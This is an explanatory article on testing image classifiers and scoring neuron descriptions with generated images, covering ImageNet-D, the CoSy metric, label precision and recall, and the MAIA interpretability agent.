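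For testers, this makes detailed prompts more promising than many general ones, especially with the larger models. Detailed prompts don't always work, though. Teotia and colleagues also found attributes that appeared in response to general prompts but rarely when explicitly requested.

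## Testing image classifiers: ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used detailed prompts to build a test for image classifiers. It took 113 object categories that occur in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, a collection for which almost 6,000 workers helped to photograph real objects against controlled backgrounds. It paired each category with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for 61,811 combinations. Each pair became a prompt, such as "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" or "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images, and each image took its label from its prompt.

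The ImageNet-D paper first tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on the whole pool of pictures. CLIP models score how well a picture matches a piece of text. To use one as a classifier, a tester compares the picture with "A photo of a [category]" for every category and picks the category with the best match.

| Test set | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
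| Generated, varied backgrounds | 95.79% |
| Generated, varied textures | 94.02% |
| Generated, varied materials | 93.75% |

CLIP's error rate was four to six times lower on the generated pictures than on ImageNet, even though the prompts specified settings that few photographs show. This is probably because each prompt changed only one thing. The generator determined the viewpoint, the lighting and how much of the object was visible, so a picture of a backpack in a wheat field may still show a very ordinary backpack.

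### From an easy pool to a hard test

To make the test difficult, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four models all misclassified. These *surrogate models* stand in for models that someone might test later. Three were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14 itself, and the fourth was a ResNet50. The researchers had tried between one and eight surrogates. Each additional surrogate lowered the accuracy of three other models not used in the selection, though the decline slowed after four.

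A picture can also fool four models because the generator failed to draw the object. Graduate students therefore went through the pictures first, and then paid workers said whether they could recognise the object in each one and whether someone could use it as that object. This left 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 varied the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

ResNet101 classified 67.66% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but 12.64% of ImageNet-D pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 67.95% to 21.90%. The background seems to have caused some of the errors. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 mistook a plunger on a badminton court for a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks.

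Zhang and colleagues also tested chatbots that accept pictures. These only had to choose between the right category and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest, so guessing would give 50%. MiniGPT-4 got 71.96% and LLaVA 49.65%.

### Why neither score estimates accuracy in use

The pool pairs every object with every background equally often, unlike any real collection of photographs. It also seems to contain few difficult pictures. The selected set contains too many, and its score doesn't depend on how common difficult pictures are.

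Suppose, for example, that models recognise 99% of easy pictures and 20% of hard ones, that 5% of a pool is hard, and that different models err independently on pictures of the same difficulty. Accuracy on the pool is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 95%. All four surrogates fail on 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the hard pictures, but on only 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, of the easy ones. Nearly all the selected pictures are therefore hard, and a new model scores about 20% on them. It would still score about 20% on the selected pictures if 0.5% of the pool were hard, which would make its accuracy on the pool about 99%, or if 30% were hard, which would make it about 75%.

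Zhang and colleagues also selected failures from ImageNet's own photographs, in the same way as for ImageNet-D. CLIP ViT-B/16 got 11.09% of those right, about half its score on ImageNet-D. Selection alone can therefore produce a larger drop with ordinary photographs, so the 46-point drop on ImageNet-D doesn't show that the generated pictures are unusually hard.

The selected pictures are still useful for finding out how classifiers fail, since people have checked them and their prompts record what was unusual. They may also help to rank models, although a model similar to the surrogates will tend to share their mistakes. That didn't decide the ranking here. Three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, but the other CLIP models still scored about 22%, while no conventional classifier exceeded 15%.

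### Other explanations for the high score

Typical-looking objects are one possible reason for CLIP's score of 94 to 96% on the pool. Another is that a generated picture usually has one main object. A photograph labelled "backpack" may also show a hiker and a bench, and the answer "bench" would be marked wrong. The lack of other objects would raise the score on generated pictures even if the backpacks were quite varied, and would still make the pool a poor guide to performance on cluttered photographs. Testing CLIP on photographs cropped to the labelled object would show how much clutter matters, but *ImageNet-D* includes no such comparison.

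Taking labels from prompts should mostly lower the score, because CLIP will often disagree with the label when the generator draws the wrong thing. Ambiguous words are an exception. If the prompt contains "crane", the generator may draw a bird, and CLIP may match the bird to "A photo of a crane", which counts as correct even if the intended category was the machine. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, note that a short class name can correspond to several visual concepts, or to one that differs systematically from ImageNet's.

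This exception is part of a broader worry that CLIP and Stable Diffusion may associate words with similar images, because both learned from captioned pictures on the web. A classifier trained only on ImageNet provides a partial check. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 100 ImageNet categories, with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the category name. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got only 68% of them right, compared with about 80% on ImageNet's photographs. So generated pictures are not necessarily easy to classify, and some of CLIP's high score may come from what it shares with the generator.

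The number of categories could also matter, since choosing among 113 names is easier than choosing among 1,000. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how many names CLIP chose from in each column. Their ResNet18 scores 57.15% in the ImageNet column, whereas Dünkel and colleagues list 71.5% for a ResNet18 on the full set. This weakly suggests that the column covers only the 113 shared categories, though the two networks may have been trained differently. If the column does cover only those categories, the photographs and the generated pictures at least show the same kinds of object.

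Together, these explanations make it hard to say how much of the gap comes from prototypical objects. Accuracy on the pool is still a poor estimate of accuracy on photographs. For CLIP, it is 19 to 29 points too high, depending on which photographs are used.

### What filtering does to a generated test

Some of the pictures on which the ResNet-50 scored 68% failed to show their category. Dünkel and colleagues first adjusted the prompt's internal representation so that the generator's output looked more like ImageNet, which raised accuracy to 74%. For their benchmark, they then made 420,000 pictures with gradually stronger changes, such as more snow or a more cartoon-like style, and filtered out those that no longer seemed to show the category, which left 192,168. People checked 300 of these and found three that didn't show the right category.

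On the filtered pictures without any added change, a ResNet-50 scored 91%. Removing botched pictures explains some of the rise, but filters also remove valid pictures that are hard to recognise. On a hand-labelled set, a filter that relied on CLIP alone caught 90% of the botched pictures and also threw out 36% of the valid ones. The researchers' own filter, which also compared each changed picture with its unchanged version, caught 88% and threw out 12%. The benchmark also required every strength of a change to pass, so a picture that became unrecognisable in heavy snow disappeared from the snow-free set as well. (The restriction to 100 categories probably contributed too. Dünkel and colleagues found that it overstated the starting accuracy, though not the drop as the changes grew stronger.)

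They also compared generated bad weather with real bad weather, using OOD-CV, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object under difficult conditions. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training photographs classified 68.4% of the dataset's bad-weather photographs correctly. On generated snow, rain and fog, its accuracy stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and declined only at higher strengths. At a strength of 1.5 in the main benchmark, people could clearly identify the intended change in only 49% of the pictures, so some of the generated weather was probably hard to see.

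Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower score on photographs to other difficulties in them, such as noise, small images and partly hidden objects. These difficulties make it harder to isolate the effect of snow, and generated pictures are better for that purpose because they can show the same scene with and without it. But a test of how often a classifier will fail in winter should include the other difficulties too.

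### Pictures that do not show their label

Keeping only the pictures that classifiers get wrong makes invalid pictures, which don't show their labelled object, much more common. Suppose 2% of a pool is invalid, and a classifier's answer differs from the label on all of these and on 3% of the valid pictures. Its measured accuracy is 95%, only two points lower than on the valid pictures alone, but the invalid pictures account for 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 40% of its apparent errors. If four surrogates all fail on every invalid picture but on only 1% of the valid ones, about two thirds of the selected pictures will be invalid. This is why ImageNet-D needed its human check. Both questions in that check named the category, which probably made workers more willing to accept a doubtful picture than if they had been asked what it showed.

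The problem is worse when a generator is used to search for failures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) started from pictures that a classifier got right and altered the generator's random starting numbers until the classifier's answer changed. Two people judged each result. With a version of Stable Diffusion and small alterations, the search found 86 apparent failures on teddy bears. Both judges agreed that 79 were valid pictures of some object, but that only 39 still showed a teddy bear, so 45% of the apparent failures were clear mistakes by the classifier. The figure was 92% for pizza and 14% for handwritten digits.

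Maryam and colleagues used human judges because automatic validators test whether a picture resembles the training data, so a good picture of the wrong object can pass. They cite Riccio and Tonella's *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), which compared such validators with the judgements of 220 people. More recent systems still depend on people. *RBT4DNN* (2025) generates tests with the newer image model FLUX.1-dev, and its developers inspected random samples themselves. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), judges can also answer "unsure", and the share of these answers is used as a measure of ambiguity.

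Making pictures more typical can reduce the number of botched ones. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this with a form of truncation that moves the generator's internal code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and smaller values move it closer to the average. In a search for handwritten digits a classifier would misread, people accepted 11 of 25 candidates as valid at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. The average visual difference between the accepted digits fell from 0.194 to 0.152, while the share of starting points that led to a valid failure doubled from 2.2% to 4.4%. These samples are small, but they show why a tester might reasonably accept less variety, since it can yield more failures worth looking at. A less varied set is a worse basis for estimating how often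 the classifier fails.

### Training on generated pictures and testing on photographs

The reverse experiment, training a classifier only on generated pictures and measuring its accuracy on real photographs, better shows what the generated pictures leave out. Ravuri and Vinyals introduced this measure in 2019 as the *classification accuracy score*. If a generator draws mugs only from the side, a classifier trained on its pictures has no examples of mugs from above and will probably misclassify photographs taken from that angle.

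Azizi and colleagues compared generators by training a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million pictures from each, with the same number in each category as ImageNet has, and testing it on ImageNet's validation photographs. A classifier trained on the real photographs scored 73.09%. With pictures from BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018, the score was 42.65%. It was 64.96% with Google's Imagen, which the researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 63.02% with an earlier diffusion model. Imagen's score rose to 69.24% when the researchers generated larger pictures and shrank them for training.

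Good-looking pictures don't guarantee a good score. BigGAN-deep had a far better FID than VQ-VAE-2, a different type of generator (6.9 against 31.11; lower is better), but a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's pictures did better, scoring 54.83%. The score for Imagen's small base pictures was best with very weak guidance, at a setting of 1.25, where 1 means no guidance.

Generated pictures can still add something that photographs lack. Azizi and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.12% by adding 1.2 million of the larger generated pictures to the real training set. With nine times as many generated pictures as real ones, accuracy fell to 73.70%. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 with extra pictures from the easy part of their pool, its accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 21.51% to 26.12%, compared with 24.78% for the same number of extra ImageNet photographs.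 The unusual backgrounds may have helped, even though they did not make the pool harder for CLIP.

### Newer generators

Those scores improved over time, but the best generator had been fine-tuned on ImageNet and used almost no guidance. Testers usually prompt a general text-to-image model instead. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) examined 13 such models from 2022 to 2025. They generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, using only the category name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on each model's pictures. They tested each classifier on photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

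| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

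With some exceptions, newer image generators made worse training data. A classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures was 98% accurate on pictures from the same model but only about 10% accurate on photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on photographs, and its accuracy on generated pictures rose as the generators became newer. A test made with a newer generator is therefore likely to be easier, at least when the prompt is just a category name. In the paper's samples, newer generators often place the object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background.

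Missing variety only partly explains the low scores. When the researchers trained classifiers on depth maps, which keep an object's shape but remove colour and texture, the disadvantage of generated pictures shrank. It grew when classifiers could see only tiny patches of texture. Unrealistic fine detail therefore also contributes to the low scores, and even a picture of an unusual subject can have this defect. But the researchers also measured coverage, the share of real photographs that had a generated picture close by in the feature space of a CLIP model. Classifiers tended to be better when they were trained on pictures from generators with higher coverage.

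Detailed prompts helped most with the models that did worst when prompted with category names. They raised coverage and accuracy on photographs but had little effect on texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues call these prompts a best case because a language model had written each one by describing a real photograph from the training set. A tester who generates pictures because they lack photographs would need another source of variety for the prompts.

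## Scoring descriptions of neurons with generated images: CoSy

A neuron's description is usually a very short prompt. When a researcher labels a neuron "coffee mug" and prompts an image model for pictures to test the label, the image model determines the mug's shape, position and surroundings. Kopf and colleagues' method, CoSy (Concept Synthesis), uses prompts like this. They describe their generated images as "prototypical for specific target explanations", where an explanation is the text attached to the neuron.

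### What a label claims

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a neuron's label as a readable approximation of the function that turns pictures into the neuron's activations. On this view, a researcher who labels a neuron "coffee mug" claims that pictures of coffee mugs activate it strongly and that the pictures that activate it strongly show coffee mugs. The label is too broad if many mugs leave the neuron inactive, and too narrow if teapots also activate it. The label doesn't describe how the neuron affects the network's output.

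Several programs produce such labels automatically. MILAN uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to find the entry in a long word list that best matches the pictures that activate the neuron. INVERT uses labelled photographs and picks the label whose photographs the neuron best separates from the rest, as measured by AUC.

Researchers have often checked these labels by comparing them with people's descriptions of the pictures that activate a neuron most. Kopf and colleagues object that this only tests agreement about those pictures. If a neuron's top 20 pictures all show mugs from the side, a person and a program may both write "mug", even if the neuron doesn't respond to mugs from any other angle.

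### How CoSy scores a label

CoSy compares a neuron's activations on the generated images, usually 50, with its activations on control images, which are natural photographs of many different things. In the experiments, the control images came from the validation part of the dataset the network was trained on. Some neurons produce a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, and CoSy averages these into a single number.

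Call the activations on the n control images a₁, …, aₙ and those on the m generated images b₁, …, bₘ. CoSy then computes two scores:

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n × m)

MAD = (mean of the b's − mean of the a's) / (standard deviation of the a's)

MAD stands for *mean activation difference*. A MAD of 4 means that the neuron's average activation is four standard deviations higher on the generated images than on the control images, where the standard deviation is that of the activations on the control images.

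Because the MAD is an average, it can be the same for a neuron that responds to only some of the generated images as for one that responds to all of them. If half the images produce activations eight standard deviations above the control mean and the other half have no effect, the MAD is 4. It is also 4 if every image produces an activation four standard deviations above the control mean. The AUC would be about 0.75 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

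### Choosing the prompt

To choose the wording of their prompts, Kopf and colleagues tested five prompts with two image models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. For each combination of prompt and model, they generated 50 pictures of each of 50 ImageNet classes. They used CLIP to turn each picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and compared the vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion XL.

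| Prompt | Similarity to photographs of the class | Similarity to each other |
|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.89 |

They chose the close-up prompt for networks trained on ImageNet because its pictures were the most similar to photographs. But the similarity was only 0.01 higher than for "photo of", and the close-up pictures were the least varied of the five sets. Stable Cascade's pictures varied even less, with similarities to each other of 0.92 to 0.94.

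Average similarity to photographs also favours typical pictures. If every vector has length 1, a picture's average similarity to a set of photographs equals its dot product with the mean of their vectors. This is highest for a picture whose vector points in the same direction as the mean. Suppose real mug photographs have an average similarity of 0.64 to each other. Their mean then has a length of about 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A new mug photograph would score 0.64 on average and a picture pointing in the mean direction would score 0.8, so 50 copies of that picture would score higher than 50 real photographs.

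A broader label doesn't necessarily produce more varied pictures either. Kopf and colleagues started from "ladybug" and "pug" and moved through increasingly general categories up to "entity", generating 50 pictures for each. They found no correlation between how general a label was and how similar its pictures were to each other. Two starting points provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that pictures generated for "animal" may cover a much smaller share of their subject than pictures generated for "pug".

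### True labels and random labels

Kopf and colleagues took 50 output neurons, whose labels are known, from each of four ImageNet networks and scored both the true class names and randomly chosen ones as descriptions. True names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for true names and close to zero for random ones.

They also repeated the test for six classes with ten different random seeds. The AUC averaged 0.998 and hardly changed from seed to seed. The lowest average, 0.992, was for "beer bottle", which also had the most varied pictures. This is consistent with variety making the test harder, but six classes are too few to show that it does.

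Generated pictures activated these output neurons only slightly more than photographs did, which is reassuring. But training pushes an output neuron to respond to every photograph of its class, including unusual ones. A neuron in an earlier layer has no such target, so it could respond to only a small part of what its label covers. The earlier neurons are the ones researchers need to label, since output neurons already have labels.

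### Comparing three labelling methods

Kopf and colleagues then compared the three labelling programs on 50 randomly chosen neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. Four of the networks were trained on ImageNet and two on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
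| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT has a built-in advantage here because it chooses its labels by maximising AUC. CLIP-Dissect had better MAD scores than INVERT on five of the six networks.

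MILAN's scores are close to chance, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to MILAN itself. It often produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think the image model's difficulty with these phrases contributed a lot to the low scores. INVERT could only choose from the dataset's own labels, and CLIP-Dissect from those labels and 20,000 common English words. Both vocabularies include many names of things that an image model can draw. The table therefore partly measures how easy each program's labels are to illustrate.

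Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be easy for people to understand, so a label that an image model can't draw may really be worse. This argument is reasonable for "nothing" but less convincing for "white areas", which a person could easily check against a photograph.

Scores were also generally lower in the earlier layers of ResNet18. Neurons there tend to respond to simple visual patterns, but the labelling programs still mostly suggested more complex things.

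### A neuron that responds only to the standard view

Suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 1 for mugs in the standard view, upright with the handle visible, and 0 for everything else. A program labels it "coffee mug". If 95% of the generated mugs have the standard view, those mugs beat every control image, and the other 5% tie with the controls. Counting a tie as one half gives

AUC = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

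Now suppose that only 40% of real mug photographs have the standard view. Using those photographs as the test gives

AUC = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70.

CoSy's formula counts ties as zero, so it would give 0.95 and 0.40 instead. The MAD would be about 2.4 times as high with generated mugs as with real ones. (Both calculations ignore the few control photographs that show mugs.)

None of the checks above would reveal the problem, because the generated mugs look like photographs of mugs, new seeds give the same score, and a random label such as "submarine" still scores about 0.5. Comparing this neuron's activations on generated and real mugs would reveal it, but Kopf and colleagues made that comparison only for output neurons.

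Even when photographs of the labelled thing exist, there may be too few for a reliable comparison. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study how far an AUC measured on a sample can be from its true value. If a share ρ of N images shows the labelled thing, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

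√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) ).

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class, so ρ is 0.001. With δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees only that the measured AUC is within about 0.19 of the true one. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case limit, but it shows why rare things are difficult to test. With 1,000 generated mugs and the same 50,000 controls, the limit falls to about 0.04. However, this limit applies to the AUC for generated mugs, which in the example is 0.275 higher than the AUC for real mugs.

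### Precision and recall of a label

What AUC and MAD measure is a separate issue from which pictures the generator returns. Oikarinen and colleagues explain it with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. They test the neuron on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it is active for the two dogs and the cat.

*Recall* is the share of neuron-activating pictures that the label covers. *Precision* is the share of pictures covered by the label that activate the neuron. (Some papers swap the two names.) *Intersection over union*, or IoU, is the number of pictures that the label covers and that also activate the neuron, divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions.

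| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same precision as "pet". Only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above the others. Researchers who show people a neuron's most activating pictures and ask whether a label fits are measuring only recall.

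CoSy's scores are closer to precision, because CoSy generates images that fit the label and checks whether they activate the neuron. Suppose the pet neuron is equally active for all pets, and 1% of the control photographs show pets. The generated images of dogs then activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the controls and as strongly as the rest, so the AUC is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Generated images of cats, or of a mix of pets, also score 0.995, because the controls are the same for every label.

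### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the metrics. Both start with inputs labeled by whether they show what the neuron is supposed to detect. In the *missing labels test*, they randomly delete half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they add positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and they counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001.

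They tried 18 metrics on vision and language models in eight settings. The table shows the average share of neurons for which the score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
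| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a metric had to exceed 90% on both tests and on simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly. Only the last five metrics in the table passed. Both of CoSy's scores failed the missing labels test, though the MAD in this comparison leaves out the division by the controls' standard deviation. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

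The failures come mostly from rare things, and for the AUC a short calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to something that appears in a share γ of the images. If half the positive labels disappear, the unlabelled half joins the controls and ties with the half that is left. The AUC falls from 1 to

1 − γ / (2(2 − γ)).

This is 0.974 for something in one image in ten, and 0.99975 for an ImageNet class, which makes up one image in a thousand. The threshold of 0.001 is arbitrary, and a lower one would count more of these falls, but 50 generated pictures are too few to detect a difference of 0.00025.

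Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the missing labels test with real subcategories on one ImageNet network, because real descriptions don't err by covering a random half of the right pictures. The AUC fell for 54% of neurons, compared with 52% when they deleted labels at random.

Another of their experiments helps to interpret CoSy's success with random labels. They took the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet network, paired each with every class name, and measured how consistently a metric scored correct pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 meaning always. MAD reached 0.9994. When they added neurons and names for 400 broader categories, MAD's result fell to 0.19. The result for CoSy's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.81, and the result for correlation fell from nearly 1 to 0.94. These tests used labelled photographs, so the image generator did not cause the drops. MAD distinguished a correct name from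 unrelated ones almost perfectly, but did badly when the alternatives included broader and narrower versions of the correct name.

AUC still has an advantage with generated pictures. Nobody has checked the control photographs for mugs, so any that show one count as negatives. If the neuron responds to them, a metric such as F1 treats this as a mistake and can penalise a correct label heavily. The AUC hardly changes, because such photographs are a tiny share of the controls. But the same insensitivity to missing image labels also lets neuron labels that are too narrow score well.

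Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to have a second model label all the pictures, including the controls. The other is to measure precision with generated pictures and recall with real ones, then combine the two scores into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023 for neurons in language models.

### When a label is too narrow and too broad at once

CoSy should be good at detecting labels that are too broad. If many mugs don't activate a neuron labeled "mug", some of the generated mugs shouldn't either, and the AUC should fall. But this works only if the generator draws the mugs that leave the neuron inactive, so a narrow set of pictures makes CoSy worse at detecting broad labels. Its metrics can't detect labels that are too narrow, even with better pictures.

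Suppose the neuron from the mug example also responds to teapots and jugs in their standard views, and that all three kinds of picture are equally common. The label "coffee mug" is too narrow, since it covers only a third of the pictures that activate the neuron. It is also too broad, since only 40% of real mugs activate the neuron. The label's F1 score on real pictures is 0.36, from a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.33, but CoSy still gives it an AUC of about 0.975.

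Combining precision on generated images with recall on real ones corrects only part of this. The generated mugs give a precision of 0.95, which with the true recall of 0.33 makes an F1 score of 0.49. The score is now lower because the label misses most of what activates the neuron, but it still overstates how reliably mugs activate the neuron.

### What CoSy's ranking supports

The best defence of CoSy is that it is meant to compare labelling methods and to expose labels that are no better than random ones, which the experiments show it can do to some extent. Neither purpose requires measuring how accurate a label is in absolute terms. If typical mugs and random photographs produce the same activations in a neuron, it is not a mug detector, however it responds to unusual mugs. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a label, as long as someone has checked that the generated images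 show what the label describes.

A high score shows only that the generator's version of the labelled thing activates the neuron more than most other photographs do. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT score above 0.9 on several networks, which is good evidence that many of their labels are related to what the neurons detect. These scores don't show whether the labels are too broad or too narrow.

The ranking of methods doesn't change if the generator inflates every method's score by the same amount, but this is unlikely when the methods write different kinds of label. The inflation can also shrink the difference between a careless label and a careful one. Suppose one program labels the mug neuron "coffee mug", and another labels it "upright coffee mug with its handle visible". With real photographs, the AUCs are 0.70 and 1. With generated pictures, they are 0.975 and 1. The order is still correct, but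 the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.025, and with 50 pictures the lower score has a standard error of about 0.015. Averaging over many neurons would make such a gap easier to detect, but the gap would still look unimportant.

This matters more when generated pictures help choose a label as well as score it, as in systems that generate new pictures while searching for a description.

### Choosing harder comparisons

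Random photographs are easy controls for a wrong label to beat. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, give the example of a neuron that detects golden retrievers but has the label "Pembroke", a breed of corgi. If the controls show only animals other than dogs, even a weak response to corgis can give the wrong label a high score. They therefore ask a language model for other members of the same category, in this case other dog breeds, and use generated pictures of them as controls. The score is again the share of pairs in which the picture of what the label names activates the neuron more than the control does.

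These controls also lower the scores of labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to all dogs, the label "golden retriever" scores close to 1 against random photographs but only about 0.5 against other breeds when ties count as one half. The controls don't help with the mug neuron, whose score stays at 0.975 because it responds to neither bowls nor glasses. The generated near misses may also be too typical. A standard picture of a bowl is easier to tell from a mug than a wide, shallow cup with its handle hidden.

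CoSy's design has also served to evaluate newer labelling methods. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, adapted it to test SemanticLens, a tool that uses CLIP-like models to search and label a network's neurons. They generated 40 pictures for every candidate label with the prompt "photograph of a" followed by the label. For each neuron, they then calculated

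score = (mean activation for the chosen label − lowest mean for any label) / (highest mean for any label − lowest mean for any label).

Because all the pictures come from the same generator, a general difference between generated pictures and photographs can't raise the score the way it could in CoSy. But the pictures for each label can still be too typical, so "coffee mug" would probably still score close to 1 for the mug neuron.

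Another problem with dividing by the range is that some label gets a score of 1 for every neuron, even if no label fits. Random labels averaged between 0.06 and 0.13 in the last block of one ResNet50, depending on the list of candidate labels, but about 0.5 in its first block. Dreyer and colleagues think the candidate labels suited the early neurons poorly, so that the highest and lowest means were close together. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance in the last block but only slightly above it in the first.

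## Agents that make their own test images: MAIA and later systems

CoSy tests a label that another program has already chosen. Other systems generate pictures while still looking for the label, and use the neuron's response to decide what to draw next. One is MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024).

MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts pictures, to write short programs that operate a set of tools. One tool finds the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that most activate a neuron. Another generates pictures from text with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a third edits generated pictures with InstructPix2Pix according to an instruction.

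### One neuron through the loop

An article from MIT describes a neuron that responds most strongly to photographs of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations. It tested each one with generated and edited pictures, in one case by adding a bow tie. If the activation rises when only the tie is new, the face and chin can't explain the rise. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating images of a pet and a child in bow ties, which tests whether the response depends on an adult in a suit.

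After each experiment, MAIA updates its list of hypotheses and writes the next program, until it settles on a description. It can also ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe what the activating regions of the pictures show. This guards against bias in how the pictures are interpreted, but MAIA's choice of which pictures to test can still be biased.

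### Results on artificial and real neurons

Nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial ones from an object detector. Each has a known target, and its activation is the detector's confidence that the target is in the picture. Some neurons respond to a single thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true target. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials. On the quarter of the neurons that human experts had also described, they preferred MAIA's description to the experts' in 53% of trials.

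The judges only chose the better of two descriptions, so these figures don't show how often either description was right. The targets are also all things that a detector finds reliably. None is like "mug, but only when upright with its handle visible", for which typical pictures would be misleading.

The researchers sampled 100 real neurons from each of three networks. Each neuron had three descriptions, one each from MILAN, MAIA and the experts. For each description, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, which made 42 prompts per neuron. A second copy of the model then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted worst. The table shows the average activation on the best-fitting pictures.

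| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA did well mostly in later layers. In the last block of the CLIP network, the average activation was 4.90 for pictures that fitted its labels and 1.39 for pictures that didn't. In the first block the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, so whether a picture fitted the label made almost no difference.

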